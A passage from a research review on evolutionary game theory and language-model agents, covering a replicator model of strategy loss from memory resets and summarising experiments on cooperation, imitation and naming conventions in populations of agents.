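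The effect of a shared store on the population depends on how agents read it. If every agent reads the same file in full before each episode, changing the file makes them all change strategy together, as replacing the model does. Selection cannot favor one identical agent over another, so it acts on the entries in the store, through the process that determines which ones stay, rank highest or disappear. If the program instead draws one entry at random for each agent, the agents differ again within an episode, and the share of entries that recommend a strategy takes the place of the population state.

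*From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, describes shared memory of goals as a way to turn isolated behaviour into coordinated action. When agents change strategy together, the outcome can also be the opposite of what individual copying produces. In a single round of the donation game, a defector in a mixed population always earns one point more than a cooperator, so copying between individuals ends in defection. But suppose all the agents follow a memory entry that recommends cooperation in one episode and an entry that recommends defection in the next. They earn 2 points each in the first episode and nothing in the second, so anyone who ranks entries by these scores will keep the cooperative one. This compares whole populations, so it does not show how the cooperative entry would fare against even one defector outside the group.

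### Copying between separate stores

The design closest to imitation dynamics gives each agent its own strategy file and lets it copy from others. After each episode, the program records every agent's score, shows each agent the file and score of a randomly chosen peer, and lets it replace its own file. The reset then clears the contexts but keeps the files. Zheng and colleagues regard the sharing of strategies and payoffs as often unrealistic for people, but software agents can do it if they have permission to read each other's files.

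*An evolutionary origin of collective decision making in humans and machines* (Wang, Su and Plotkin, 2026) gives a good specification of what such a program would have to do. Its simulated individuals vote on the answer to a prediction problem, and each bases its opinion on one factor. An individual compares its average payoff over many rounds with that of a random member of its group, and adopts the other's strategy with the Fermi probability. Averaging over many rounds removes most of the luck that misleads people who copy every better earner. In most of the simulations, individuals also have a 2% chance of drawing a new strategy at random. A strategy is two numbers, the factor to watch and the weight to give it, so every copy is exact.

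In the same model, the outcome depends on what the score measures. When individuals earn more for their own correct opinions, imitation leads everyone to watch the single most informative factor, and the group loses the variety of opinions it needs. When they earn something only if their opinion could have changed their group's verdict, a two-layer population evolves accurate answers to problems on which a single vote does no better than chance. Payoff-biased copying spreads whatever the score rewards, and in a system of agents someone has to choose what that is.

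An agent that searches its peers' files for text resembling its own task notes will mostly find strategies similar to its own. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm analyse players who compare themselves mainly with users of similar strategies. A strategy that does well against the population as a whole, but worse than similar strategies, can then become less common, which cannot happen under the plain replicator equation. In the long run, though, a strategy that always earns less than some alternative still dies out, and if the population settles down, it settles where nobody could gain by switching.

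### When stored strategies get lost

Real persistence is likely to be partial. Files get deleted, retrieval misses the right note, and users start new agents with empty stores. The following model is an illustration, not an established result about agents. It takes replicator growth for a favoured strategy with a constant payoff advantage a, and adds a term for memory loss:

dx/dt = a x(1 − x) + d(q − x)

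Here x is the share of agents using the favoured strategy and d is the rate at which agents lose their stored strategy. An agent that loses its strategy falls back on its base tendency and starts with the favoured strategy with probability q. It then keeps whichever strategy it started with until it copies another or loses its memory again. A stored strategy lasts 1/d units of time on average.

Setting the right-hand side to zero gives the share at which copying and forgetting balance:

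x* = [(a − d) + √((a − d)² + 4adq)] / 2a

With an advantage of 0.2 and a base tendency of 10%, the results are as follows.

| Loss rate d | Average life of a stored strategy | Long-run share of the favoured strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unlimited | 100% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 20 | 78% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 59% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 32% |
| 1 | 1 | 12% |

At a loss rate of 0.1, copying adds about 4.9 percentage points per unit of time and forgetting removes the same amount. At a loss rate of 1, the population barely differs from one without memory, even though every agent copies better earners whenever it can. The effect of copying depends on the loss rate relative to the payoff advantage, so the smaller the advantage, the longer memory must last for copying to have much effect.

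If no agent ever starts with the favoured strategy (q = 0), its long-run share is 1 − d/a. This share falls to zero once agents lose the strategy as fast as its advantage can spread it. A new strategy that the model would not produce unprompted can therefore persist only if agents store it.

The timing of the losses also matters. In the equation, resets are scattered, so an agent that loses its strategy can soon copy it back from others that still have it. Suppose instead that the operator wipes every file at once, every ten units of time, so that each agent loses its memory as often as before. The share then climbs from 10% to about 45% before each wipe and falls back to 10%, averaging around 25%. With scattered resets, it stays at 59%. The same sawtooth appears within matches, on a shorter scale and for a different reason.

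A reset can do more lasting damage to a strategy that has an advantage only when enough agents use it. In the ten-round donation game, tit-for-tat's advantage over always defect is 1.8x − 0.1 points per round, where x is the share of agents using tit-for-tat. This is negative when fewer than one agent in eighteen uses it. If this replaces the constant advantage, with a loss rate of 0.1 and a base tendency of 5%, a population that starts with mostly tit-for-tat players settles at about 94% tit-for-tat, because scattered losses never take it below the threshold. If the operator wipes every file simultaneously, even once, the share drops below the threshold to 5% and then drifts down to about 4%, where it stays.

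### Resets as mutation

Adding a term of this kind is an old idea. Bauer, Broom and Alonso (2019), in *The Stabilisation of Equilibria in Evolutionary Game Dynamics through Mutation*, study the replicator-mutator equation

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄) + M(cᵢ − xᵢ)

in which fᵢ is the fitness of type i, f̄ is the average, M is the mutation rate and cᵢ is the probability that a mutant becomes type i. (They write it for several populations at once.) With two strategies and a constant difference in fitness, this is the loss model under other names. They derive it from a more general equation by assuming weak selection, weak mutation, and mutation probabilities that depend only on the new type. That last assumption is a strong one for organisms, since a mutant usually resembles its parent. It suits a reset much better, because an agent with an empty context starts from the same base tendency whatever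 it was doing before.

Their main result is that mutation can stabilize a population. In rock-paper-scissors, the shares of the three strategies cycle forever under the plain replicator equation, but in some versions of the game even a little mutation makes them settle close to the equilibrium. By analogy, a small amount of forgetting might damp cycles in a group of agents that copy each other.

*Replicator-mutator dynamics for public goods games with institutional incentives* (Balabanova, Duong and Han, 2025) distinguishes losing a strategy from miscopying one. Additive mutation makes players change strategy spontaneously at a steady rate, as scattered resets do. Multiplicative mutation comes from errors in reproduction, so it depends on how much copying there is, as an agent's rewriting of a borrowed file does. In a game where players decide whether to pay into a common pot, either kind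 of mutation prevents contributors from taking over the whole population. When both are present and no institution rewards or punishes anyone, the population has a single equilibrium, in which contributors are a minority but never die out.

### Agents that rewrite and reason

Even if files lasted forever, every agent read its own, and better scores led to more copying, the model would still leave out two things that language-model agents do.

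Agents rewrite what they copy. A tit-for-tat player's file might read "cooperate, but defect after a defection". If a peer summarises this as "be cooperative", the copy is a different strategy, unconditional cooperation. In the half-and-half population described earlier, tit-for-tat gains ground, but unconditional cooperation in its place would lose ground. The damage depends on when agents rewrite. Under proportional imitation, nobody copies a peer with an equal payoff, so if a failed copy only leaves a defector defecting, errors slow the spread of tit-for-tat without stopping it. If agents also keep revising their existing files, any revision could drop the clause about defection, and the effect is closer to the loss term.

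Rewriting also differs from the random change that mutation models usually assume. An agent may see a flaw in a file and fix it. It may also move the text towards what the model would have written without the file, in which case repeated copying would bring the population back towards the base tendency even without a reset. Experiments are needed to determine which is more common.

Language-model agents can also use reasoning to find strategies that nobody uses. Imitation only spreads strategies already in use, so even Schlag's population finds the best action only among those present at the start. An agent that reads the rules of a game can work out a good reply without meeting anyone who uses it, which removes the factor xⱼ from the protocol. With two strategies and an advantage of 0.2, the favoured share then grows at 0.2(1 − x) instead of 0.2x(1 − x). Starting from 1%, it reaches about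 87% after ten units of time, compared with 7% under imitation. Starting from zero, it reaches 86%, whereas under imitation it stays at zero.

Random innovation, like the 2% chance in Wang and colleagues' model, is a poor substitute for reasoning. Reasoned strategies are aimed at the current opponents, and agents that share the same weights may well think of the same one in the same episode. To tell whether a new strategy spread through such a group by imitation or by independent reasoning, a researcher would need to check how fast it grew when it was rare. Growth by imitation starts slowly and speeds up as examples accumulate, while growth by independent reasoning is fastest at the beginning.

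## Experiments on adaptation within one repeated game

In the simplest experiments with language-model agents, two or more agents play one repeated game, with no copying and no memory kept after the game ends. If the argument about fixed maps is right, whatever the agents do during the game is part of strategies they had from the start, and the experiments measure those strategies.

### How much history an agent can see

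The largest experiment of this kind, in *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), ran games of up to 500 rounds and varied how many past rounds appeared in the context, from none to 80. Most earlier studies stopped after ten rounds or fewer. Those earlier studies found that models could cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma but often would not forgive a defection.

They used seven open-weight models, from Mistral-7B to GPT-OSS-120B, and four games: the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, the traveler's dilemma and a trust game. In the public goods game, three players decide whether to contribute to a common pot. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a claim, and the one with the lower claim gains a bonus at the other's expense, so cooperating means naming the highest possible claim. In their version of the trust game, two cooperators get 10 points each and two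 defectors get 4 each. Each group consisted of copies of one model. They told the agents that there was a 99% chance of another round and that they should maximise their long-run total, and asked them to reason in writing before choosing. They ran each setting three times.

Showing the agents no history in effect resets them after every round. In the prisoner's dilemma, the seven models cooperated between 3% and 82% of the time with no history, and all of them cooperated at least 99% of the time with one visible round. Extending the history beyond the first few rounds, though, usually reduced cooperation. Liu and colleagues classify 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game this way, with drops of 3 to 85 percentage points between 2 and 80 visible rounds.

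| Model and game | Cooperation, 2 rounds visible | Cooperation, 80 rounds visible |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 92.7% | 7.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 92.1% | 20.6% |
| Llama-4-Scout, public goods game | 82.6% | 45.8% |
| Mistral-7B, trust game | 37.8% | 34.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prisoner's dilemma | 100% | 100% |

The other ten combinations kept cooperation high. Liu and colleagues define this as at least 95% at every history length, but they apply the criterion loosely. For instance, they include Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in the trust game, where it dipped to 90%. Five of the ten combinations are in the prisoner's dilemma, and GPT-OSS-120B kept cooperation high in one game but not another, so the effect depends on the game as well as the model.

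### Rigid within a run, different between runs

Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to how long defections stay in the context. Suppose one agent defects, perhaps by chance, and the other retaliates. If the agents see only the last two rounds, both moves soon drop out of the context and the agents can start afresh. If they see the last 80, the moves stay for 80 rounds and further defections accumulate. A Gemma agent that saw two rounds wrote that it would switch to cooperation to break up a run of defections, while the same model with 80 rounds wrote that it would keep mirroring an opponent who always defected.

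A toy model with invented numbers shows why pairs that see a long record rarely switch between cooperating and defecting. Suppose a pair cooperates in 90% of rounds when most of the rounds it can see were cooperative, and in 10% of rounds otherwise. A defecting pair that sees the last three rounds switches once two of them are cooperative, which takes about 60 rounds on average. A defecting pair that sees the last 79 rounds needs 40 cooperative ones, which will practically never happen in a 500-round game when only 10% of rounds are cooperative. Early in the game, however, the record is short no matter how many rounds a pair is allowed to see, so a few chance moves determine whether it settles into cooperation or defection.

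The results have this shape. In the public goods game, the standard deviation of Llama-4-Scout's cooperation rate across runs was 0.2 percentage points with 2 visible rounds and 24 with 80. GPT-OSS-120B in the traveler's dilemma, with 40 visible rounds, averaged 34% with a standard deviation of 47 points. For three runs, those figures fit one with nearly full cooperation and two with almost none. (Three runs are very few for measuring this kind of spread.)

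All the players in those three games had the same strategy and differed only in their histories, but someone who saw only the last rounds might take them for one pair of cooperators and two pairs of defectors.

### Replacing the record

Liu and colleagues tested five models in the trust game to separate the effect of the history's length from the effect of its content. They kept 80 rounds in the context but replaced most of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. The middle column below shows the result when only the latest two rounds were real.

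| Model | 80 real rounds | 78 invented, 2 real | 2 real rounds only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.5% | 84.0% | 51.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.4% | 36.3% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.9% | 97.4% | 50.8% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 2.2% | 87.9% | 45.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.8% | 45.4% | 37.8% |

So a long context does not by itself prevent cooperation. Liu and colleagues do not stress it, but every model cooperated more with the invented record than with two real rounds alone (last column). This suggests that the swap both removed a bad history and gave the agents 78 rounds of evidence that their partner could be trusted. The effect faded quickly as real rounds returned, and with 40 of them, Llama-4-Scout's cooperation was back down to 12%.

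A variant in the traveler's dilemma mixed defections into the invented record, and GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation fell from 42% to 3%.

Written reasoning often made the decline steeper. With 80 visible rounds in the trust game, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 7% of the time when it reasoned first and 100% when it gave only its choice. This is an extreme case because Liu and colleagues report, for each model, the game in which reasoning did the most damage. Reasoning helped in other cases. Gemma did better in the public goods game when it reasoned, whereas without reasoning it earned the mutual-defection payoff at nearly every history length.

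### Little or no learning across rounds

In other experiments, agents barely change from round to round even when they could profit from doing so. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) mostly studies single auctions, but in one test bidders saw the outcomes of earlier auctions, and they showed no meaningful learning. GPT-4o, the paper's reference model, had room to improve. In second-price auctions, the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, and the best bid is what the item is worth to the bidder. GPT-4o's bids in these auctions were off by about 9% of the average correct bid, and were usually too low. In first-price auctions, they were off by about 28%.

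This is only modest evidence that the model could not learn. In a second-price auction, bidding slightly too low changes the outcome only if someone else's bid falls between that bid and the bidder's true value, so most results show no sign of a mistake. GPT-4o is also an old model now.

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, argues that the general type of game determines a language model's level of reasoning, which then stays fixed throughout. In level-k theory, a player's level is the number of steps ahead they reason. A level-0 player ignores the others' reasoning, a level-1 player chooses the best reply to level 0, and so on. The evidence comes from Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, playing a ten-round public goods game in groups of four with 20 tokens each per round. In the human data that Teo uses for comparison, contributions fell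 by 0.91 tokens a round. The models' contributions rose at every size, by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens a round on average.

Agents may be responding to each other even when their contributions stay flat or rise. Teo also asked models how much they would give for various average contributions by the others. For each extra token in that average, the largest model gave 0.47 to 0.70 tokens more, depending on the sampling temperature, which is about what people do. If everyone in a group gives 5 tokens plus half of the others' average from the previous round, and they all start at 8 tokens, contributions rise to 9, then 9.5, and level off at 10. The graph looks almost flat even though each agent responds to the others in every round. Contributions in human groups decline partly because the members differ, whereas the agents in each of Teo's groups are identical.

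The results on the end of the game are clearer. A player who reasons backwards from a known last round has no reason to contribute in it. The largest model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end, so the description of the game affected its contributions. But it kept contributing in a round explicitly marked as the last one, at all but one of the temperature settings. Teo notes that larger frontier models in another benchmark do defect in the last round, so only small models may keep contributing.

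In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), behaviour changed much more within a run, and the instructions seem to account for most of the change. In one of the games, two agents bid for shares of a resource worth 2 points in total, and each gets a share in proportion to its bid. At the Nash equilibrium, where neither agent can gain by changing only its own bid, each bids 0.5 and is left with 0.5 after paying. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half the resource but is left with 0.9.

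Agents built on Google's Gemini Pro ended at the equilibrium when the prompt told them to consider only the current round. When it told them to maximise their total over several rounds, they changed their bids very slowly, and the outcome depended on their random opening bids. A third prompt explained that everyone would gain by lowering their bids together, and advised the agents to match low bids and punish high ones. With that prompt, they settled near the outcome with the highest total payoff. They did adapt their bids from round to round, but the rule for doing so came largely from the prompt.

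### Larger payoffs and the evolutionary baseline

*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) compares this kind of play directly with an evolutionary model. Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number leaves a game's best replies unchanged, and in the replicator equation it changes only how fast strategy shares change. Under the Fermi rule, it also changes how reliably learners copy the better earner. In the donation game, the 0.69 chance of copying tit-for-tat rises to 0.9997 if all payoffs are ten times larger and falls to 0.502 if they are a hundred times smaller.

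Han and colleagues simulated 100 players who copied each other by this rule and chose among four strategies, including tit-for-tat and always defect. Raising the payoff scale from 0.25 to 1,000 increased the long-run share of always defect from 45% to nearly 100%. They then had five commercial models play 10,000 ten-round prisoner's dilemmas, each model against itself, at ten payoff scales from 0.01 to 1,000. They labelled each player with the one of the four strategies that its moves most resembled. At scales of 0.25 and above, always defect accounted for only 26% to 31% of the labels, and its share fell as payoffs grew over the full range.

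The two curves therefore run in opposite directions, and this held for all 80 sets of parameters that Han and colleagues tried in the simulation. However, the models differed widely from one another. GPT-5.4 Nano and Grok 4.20 account for most of the fall in the models' average. Grok's cooperation rate ranged from 27% to 91% across the scales, while Qwen3 became slightly less cooperative as payoffs rose.

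In the matches, no player copies another, and only the numbers in the prompt change with the scale. The disagreement between the curves is therefore not evidence against the Fermi rule, nor would agreement have been evidence for it. Han and colleagues make the same point when they describe the gap as one between selection among rules and fixed agents. The matches do confirm Huynh and colleagues' finding that the models' strategies depend on the units of the payoffs, which makes any cooperation rate measured at a single scale hard to generalise.

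The strategy labels are also rough. About 95% of the tit-for-tat labels went to players whose moves fitted none of the four strategies exactly. In a separate analysis, Han and colleagues found that each model's next move depended more on its own previous move than on its partner's. That would fit the rigid play in long games, but it could also result from pooling the agents, half of which had instructions to be cooperative and half to be selfish. A mixture of steady cooperators and steady defectors would produce the same pattern even if no agent's next move depended on its last one.

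### When training makes the change last

Liu and colleagues changed the model's weights by training Mistral-7B on 1,751 passages of reasoning about future rounds in the public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rate rose from 50% to 99.9% in that game and from 35% to 100% in the trust game, which was not in the training data. They chose the passages for their style of reasoning, regardless of the action taken, but 98% of such passages ended in cooperation, so the model may partly have learned just to cooperate. It also played with copies of itself, so the experiment didn't show whether a defector could exploit it.

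Weis and colleagues trained small recurrent networks, which are much simpler than language models, to adapt to their opponents. Each network played half its training matches against another learning network and half against a random fixed strategy, defined by its probability of cooperating in the opening round and after each of the four possible outcomes of a round. The networks were not told which opponent they faced, so to earn a high payoff they had to work it out from the opponent's moves and adjust within 100 rounds. The researchers call this skill in-context best response.

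The learners also ended up cooperating with each other. The experiment with the frozen model showed that an agent that adapts within a match can be extorted. When Weis and colleagues trained two extortionate agents against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation during the match, and training then strengthened that tendency in the weights. Learners ended in mutual defection if they were told their opponent's identity at the start or never met the random strategies. The effect is also somewhat fragile, since with a second training method some pairs of extortionate agents moved towards cooperation but later fell back.

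The only lasting change is in how the learners adjust within a match, which training alters over many thousands of matches. But each learner changes in response to its own rewards and never copies another, so even this change is closer to individual learning than to imitation.

### From one game to a population

A single repeated game shows only how an agent responds to the histories that occur in it. For example, Gemma agents that cooperate in every round of the prisoner's dilemma never show what they would do after a defection. To test responses to other histories, a researcher can write any invented history into the context and record the reply, as Liu and colleagues did with their cooperative records.

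Experiments of this kind cannot show a population changing, but their measurements can be used to calculate how copying would change one. Liu and colleagues also mixed agents with different amounts of visible history. In one three-player public goods game, a Mistral agent that saw 2 rounds played with two that saw 80. All three had the same weights, but their strategies differed because an agent cannot respond to rounds it does not see. The short-memory agent contributed 71% of the time and the long-memory agents 49%.

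The reported payoffs fit a game that multiplies the pooled contributions by 1.5 and splits them equally. On that basis, the short-memory agent in the mixed group earned about 1.14 points a round and the other two about 1.35 each. Yet agents in groups with only short memories earned about 1.38, compared with 1.25 in groups with only long memories. If agents could copy the memory setting of a better earner in their own mixed group, long memory would spread and contributions would fall, but short memory would spread if they compared themselves with agents in the uniform groups.

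## Experiments on copying among agents within one run

Payoff-biased copying requires an agent to see what other agents do and how well each is doing. Several research groups have given language-model agents this information during a run, usually by listing their peers' recent moves and earnings in the context. Nothing carries over to the next run in these experiments, so any copying can affect behavior only within a single run.

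### Selection, conformity and drift

The effect of copying on a population depends on how agents choose what to copy. Suppose 60% of a population uses option A, the rest use option B, and everyone revises once. If each agent copies a random peer regardless of payoff, A's expected share stays at 60%. Over many revisions, the actual share changes at random, a process called drift, until everyone uses the same option, which is A in 60% of such populations. If each agent instead looks at three random peers and copies the majority, A's expected share rises to 64.8% after one revision. This rule, called conformity, favors A only because A is already more common.

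Selection depends on payoffs. If A earns two points less than B and agents copy by the Fermi rule with a selection strength of 1, A's share falls from a majority to about 42%.

The same agent can respond to both a strategy's payoff and the number of agents using it. *Public Goods Game on Complex Networks* (2026) simulates agents that use both payoff-based imitation and conformity, whereas some earlier models divided the population into agents that follow payoffs and agents that conform. The modeller writes the copying rule in these simulations, but researchers have to infer it from behaviour when the agents are language models, because nobody writes it.

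### Villagers who copy and villagers who read

One experiment ran the same game with both sorts of agent. In Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, ten villagers fish from a lake that can hold 300 fish. Each round, a villager chooses an effort e between 0 and 1 and catches

h = α e R

where R is the number of fish in the lake and α is the efficiency of fishing. The fish that remain, R⁺, then breed, and the next round starts with

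R⁺ + r R⁺ (1 − R⁺/300)

The growth rate r is 0.6 in a rich environment and 0.2 in a harsh one. The fish stock regrows fastest when the lake is half full, by 45 fish a round in the rich environment and 15 in the harsh one. Villagers eat a fixed amount each round and starve if their accumulated payoff drops below zero. They can also fine each other, and they adopt a shared norm about fishing. A run counts as a failure once the stock collapses or a villager starves.

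The rule-based villagers fit the theory closely. Each villager's strategy is a short list of numbers, including its effort, how often it checks on others and the largest catch it treats as acceptable. Villagers copy each other's numbers using the Fermi rule applied to average payoffs, sometimes with a small random change.

The language-model villagers have a written personal strategy instead, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations" for an altruist or "Take as much as you can before others do" for a selfish agent. The prompt gives them other villagers' efforts and payoffs and asks them to update their own strategy. They do not see their peers' personal strategies, and no rule makes them copy anyone. (In *From Solo to Social Learning* (2026), by contrast, agents can copy each other's skill files.)

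In the rich environment, rule-based populations that were half altruistic and half selfish survived longest. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to their greater variety, which gave selection more variation to act on. Mixed populations of language-model agents had no consistent advantage. The researchers suggest that behaviour was "stickier to the initial norm" because these agents updated only in context, without explicit copying.

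That fits the theory, but they did not test it directly, for instance by letting the language-model agents copy a peer's written strategy. Some of their other results suggest that the agents followed the model's base tendency more than the norm they started with. In the rich environment, the choice of model accounted for 28% of the variance in survival time, and the starting mix of altruists and selfish agents for only 2%. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o typically lasted about 30 rounds whatever their initial strategies, while DeepSeek-R1 often reached the limit of 50. The norms also changed during a run. In one set of examples, GPT-4o agents proposed an effort of 1.0 at the start, 0.8 or lower by round 20, and 0.6 or lower by round 30.

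### Removing peer information and the vote

Gupta and colleagues then tested what the two social channels contributed. One channel gave agents information about their peers' outcomes, and the other was a vote in which each agent proposed a community policy in words and the group adopted the most popular proposal. The researchers ran DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B with both channels, with each one alone, and with neither.

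| What the agents had | Average survival in rounds |
|---|---|
| Neither | 16.2 |
| Peers' outcomes only | 17.6 |
| Vote only | 27.1 |
| Both | about 23.0 |

The last figure follows from the other three and the overall average of 21.0, because each condition had the same number of runs. The vote added roughly 5 to 11 rounds. Information about peers added just over one round without the vote and subtracted about four with it.

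Survival varied widely around the averages. With the vote only, populations that started out selfish survived 38.2 rounds. In the same condition, GPT-4o populations survived 16.7 rounds, compared with 32.3 for the other two models. The significance tests are also weak, because the reported statistics imply that each condition was compared with a pool that included its own runs.

Gupta and colleagues suggest that information about successful peers may have hurt because agents imitated short-term winners. The villager who fishes hardest in any given round catches the most, so an agent that copied the best earner would increase its effort and help empty the lake. Copying spreads defection in a single round of the donation game in much the same way. The survival times are compatible with this explanation but can't establish it. That would require tracking whose effort each agent moved towards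 after seeing the payoffs.

The vote has a different effect because every agent receives the same winning text. The group changes its behaviour together, as it does when all agents read a shared store in full. An agent can gain by fishing harder while the others hold back only if it ignores the policy.

### Copying positions on a grid

A second experiment did measure copying. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026) had groups of 16 agents search a grid of 101 by 101 cells for 15 rounds. Each cell had a hidden payoff between 0 and 100, and each agent was linked to three neighbours. Every round was a separate call to the model, gpt-oss-120b, and the program put the full history of the agent's and its neighbours' choices and payoffs back into the context.

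He and colleagues also tested two statistical search programs, which estimate payoffs across the grid from the results available to them and pick the most promising cell. The researchers counted a choice as copying if it was within three cells of any neighbour's choice in the previous round. Mason and Watts had people play the same game on different landscapes in a 2012 experiment.

| Players | Choices counted as copying | Correlation between a player's copying rate and payoff |
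|---|---|---|
| Language-model agents, default prompt | 77% | 0.25 |
| Language-model agents, told to start at random | 86% | 0.42 |
| People | 54% | 0.69 |
| Statistical search programs | 74% to 75% | 0.87 to 0.90 |

From these figures, He and colleagues conclude that the language-model agents mostly copied positions and paid little attention to payoffs.

The language-model agents' 77% copying rate is weaker evidence of copying than it looks, because some of it could come from similar reasoning. The statistical programs have no rule for copying a neighbour, yet about three quarters of their choices count as copies, because programs that work from the same results tend to reach the same peak. Under the default prompt, 7,677 of the language-model agents' 7,680 first choices were the centre of the grid, so an agent that stayed near the centre in round two counted as copying its neighbours.

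The correlation is also an indirect measure of payoff bias. It compares how often each player copied over the whole game with how much it earned, so it doesn't show whether an agent with one neighbour on 90 points and another on 40 would copy the higher scorer. The agents clearly used payoffs somehow, since their last-round average was between 84 and 91, depending on the difficulty of the landscape, and random choice would have given 39 to 47. Hiding the neighbours' payoffs, as Grujić and Lenaerts did with people, would be a more direct test.

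The identical first moves illustrate a limit of imitation. Agents with the same weights and an empty history start in the same place, so at first they have nothing better to copy. Adding one sentence that told them to choose their first cell at random raised the average payoff over the game by 9.4 points. It also raised the share of games in which the group found a payoff of at least 99, from between 25% and 54% to between 62% and 76%. By the last round, however, the agents were only two or three cells apart on average with or without the added sentence, compared with ten for people.

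### Human averages from identical agents

Groups of agents can also behave like groups of people even when the individual agents respond to their neighbours differently than people do. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) used LLM agents to repeat a large human experiment in which each player on a network makes a single choice, to cooperate or defect, that applies to all their neighbours. Two cooperators earn 7 each, and two defectors earn nothing. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 10 and the cooperator earns nothing. Each agent's prompt contained only the previous round, including its neighbours' choices and payoffs.

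The nine open-weight models they tried on a regular grid of 625 players differed widely. They chose Llama 4 for the main comparison because its average cooperation was closest to people's, so part of the agreement between the model and people is due to that choice. Llama 4's cooperation fell early and then levelled off, as people's had.

People and agents were much less alike at the individual level. On the grid, people cooperated in 37% of rounds on average and agents in 29%. The standard deviation between players was 17 percentage points for people but only 7 for agents. When the program changed everyone's neighbours each round, it was 21 points for people and 5 for agents.

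This is expected of a uniform population, whose members can differ only through chance and what their neighbours do. On a second network, where players had between 2 and 16 neighbours, the agents varied almost as much as people did (15 points, compared with 16 for people). That is probably because agents with different numbers of neighbours receive different inputs, not necessarily because their strategies differed.

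The agents also responded to their neighbours differently from people. On the grid, the relationship between neighbours' cooperation and an agent's own cooperation after a defection was the reverse of that in people. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues replaced a fifth of the agents with players that chose at random. This made the rise and fall of cooperation on the fixed networks more like the human pattern, but the agents' response rules still differed from people's. A population curve that matches the human one is therefore poor evidence that agents imitate as people do. The response curves also relate agents' choices to their neighbours' choices but not to their neighbours' earnings, so they cannot separate conformity from payoff-biased copying.

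### Agreeing on a name

In a naming game, two randomly chosen agents each pick a name from a list, and both gain if they pick the same one. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran this game with groups of 24 agents and ten single-letter names. Each agent gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. An agent's context started with no past interactions and then held its last five, including both players' choices and its own score. The prompt contained no mention of a larger population.

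With three of the four models tested, the whole group agreed on a single name by round 15, while groups of Llama 2 agents took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

Ashery and colleagues examined a version with two names, Q and M, played by Llama 3.1. After its first interaction, an agent kept its name 99.4% of the time if the names had matched and switched 97.3% of the time if they had not.

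If agents always kept a name after a match and switched after a mismatch, the group could never agree. When a Q player met an M player, each would switch to the other's name, leaving the share of each name unchanged. Agreement therefore depends on how agents respond to longer histories. After two mismatches in a row, an agent that had just played Q switched to M 85% of the time, but one that had just played M switched to Q only 45% of the time. This asymmetry favors M, although agents with empty memories chose the two names about equally often. Ashery and colleagues call M the strong name and Q the weak one.

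### Names that spread against payoffs

Both partners in a naming game receive the same payoff, so an agent that compares its payoff with its partner's finds no difference and, under proportional imitation, would never copy. The payoff still affects the agent's next choice, but as information about its own success, so the process is closer to private learning than to payoff-biased copying.

Agreement alone can't rule out selection, because conformity and copying better earners would both lead agents to agree. Agents who use the more common name also earn more. If 60% of agents use Q, a Q player expects 40 points and an M player 10.

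Experiments with committed minorities are more informative. Once a group had agreed on one of two names, Ashery and colleagues added committed agents that always used the other. A lone committed agent loses 50 points each time it meets a member of the majority, while members of the majority nearly always gain 100 when they meet each other. Copying based on payoff and following the majority would both work against the new name. Yet in Llama 3 populations, a committed minority of 2% was enough to overturn the weak name. In Llama 3.1 populations, the weak name was replaced without any committed agents. A Llama 2 population needed 67%.

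A name can spread in these groups even though it is rare and has a lower payoff. The cause seems to be the language model's own bias toward one name, which appears only when the context contains certain histories. In standard evolutionary models, this bias would be closer to biased mutation than to selection by payoff.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, provide a way to check whether drift could explain this result, because drift between two equally common options should give each an even chance of winning in groups of any size. They again gave agents a memory of five interactions and a choice of two words. These limits allow only 1,365 possible memories, so they could extract the model's probability of choosing each word for every memory and use the resulting table to simulate very large groups. The word pairs,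 such as "White" and "African", had known social associations.

For that pair, GPT-4o agents with empty memories were neutral, but groups of them were not.

| Group size | Runs that settled on "African", among those that reached agreement |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

Chance has a large effect in small groups, where a few early interactions can decide the outcome. In larger groups, chance averages out and the model's small, memory-dependent bias decides nearly every run. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Groups could also reverse individual preferences, as when single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay" but groups of six or more favoured "gay".

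These results are evidence against pure drift in the naming game, though pure drift may be a better description where a language model has no preference among the options. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) uses a mathematical model of copying and innovation, with no term for payoff or quality, to reproduce the mix of usernames that agents chose on a public wiki.

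### What ends with the run

Flint and colleagues also wrote an equation for very large groups. If x_k is the share of agents with memory k, then

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ P_k(i, j)

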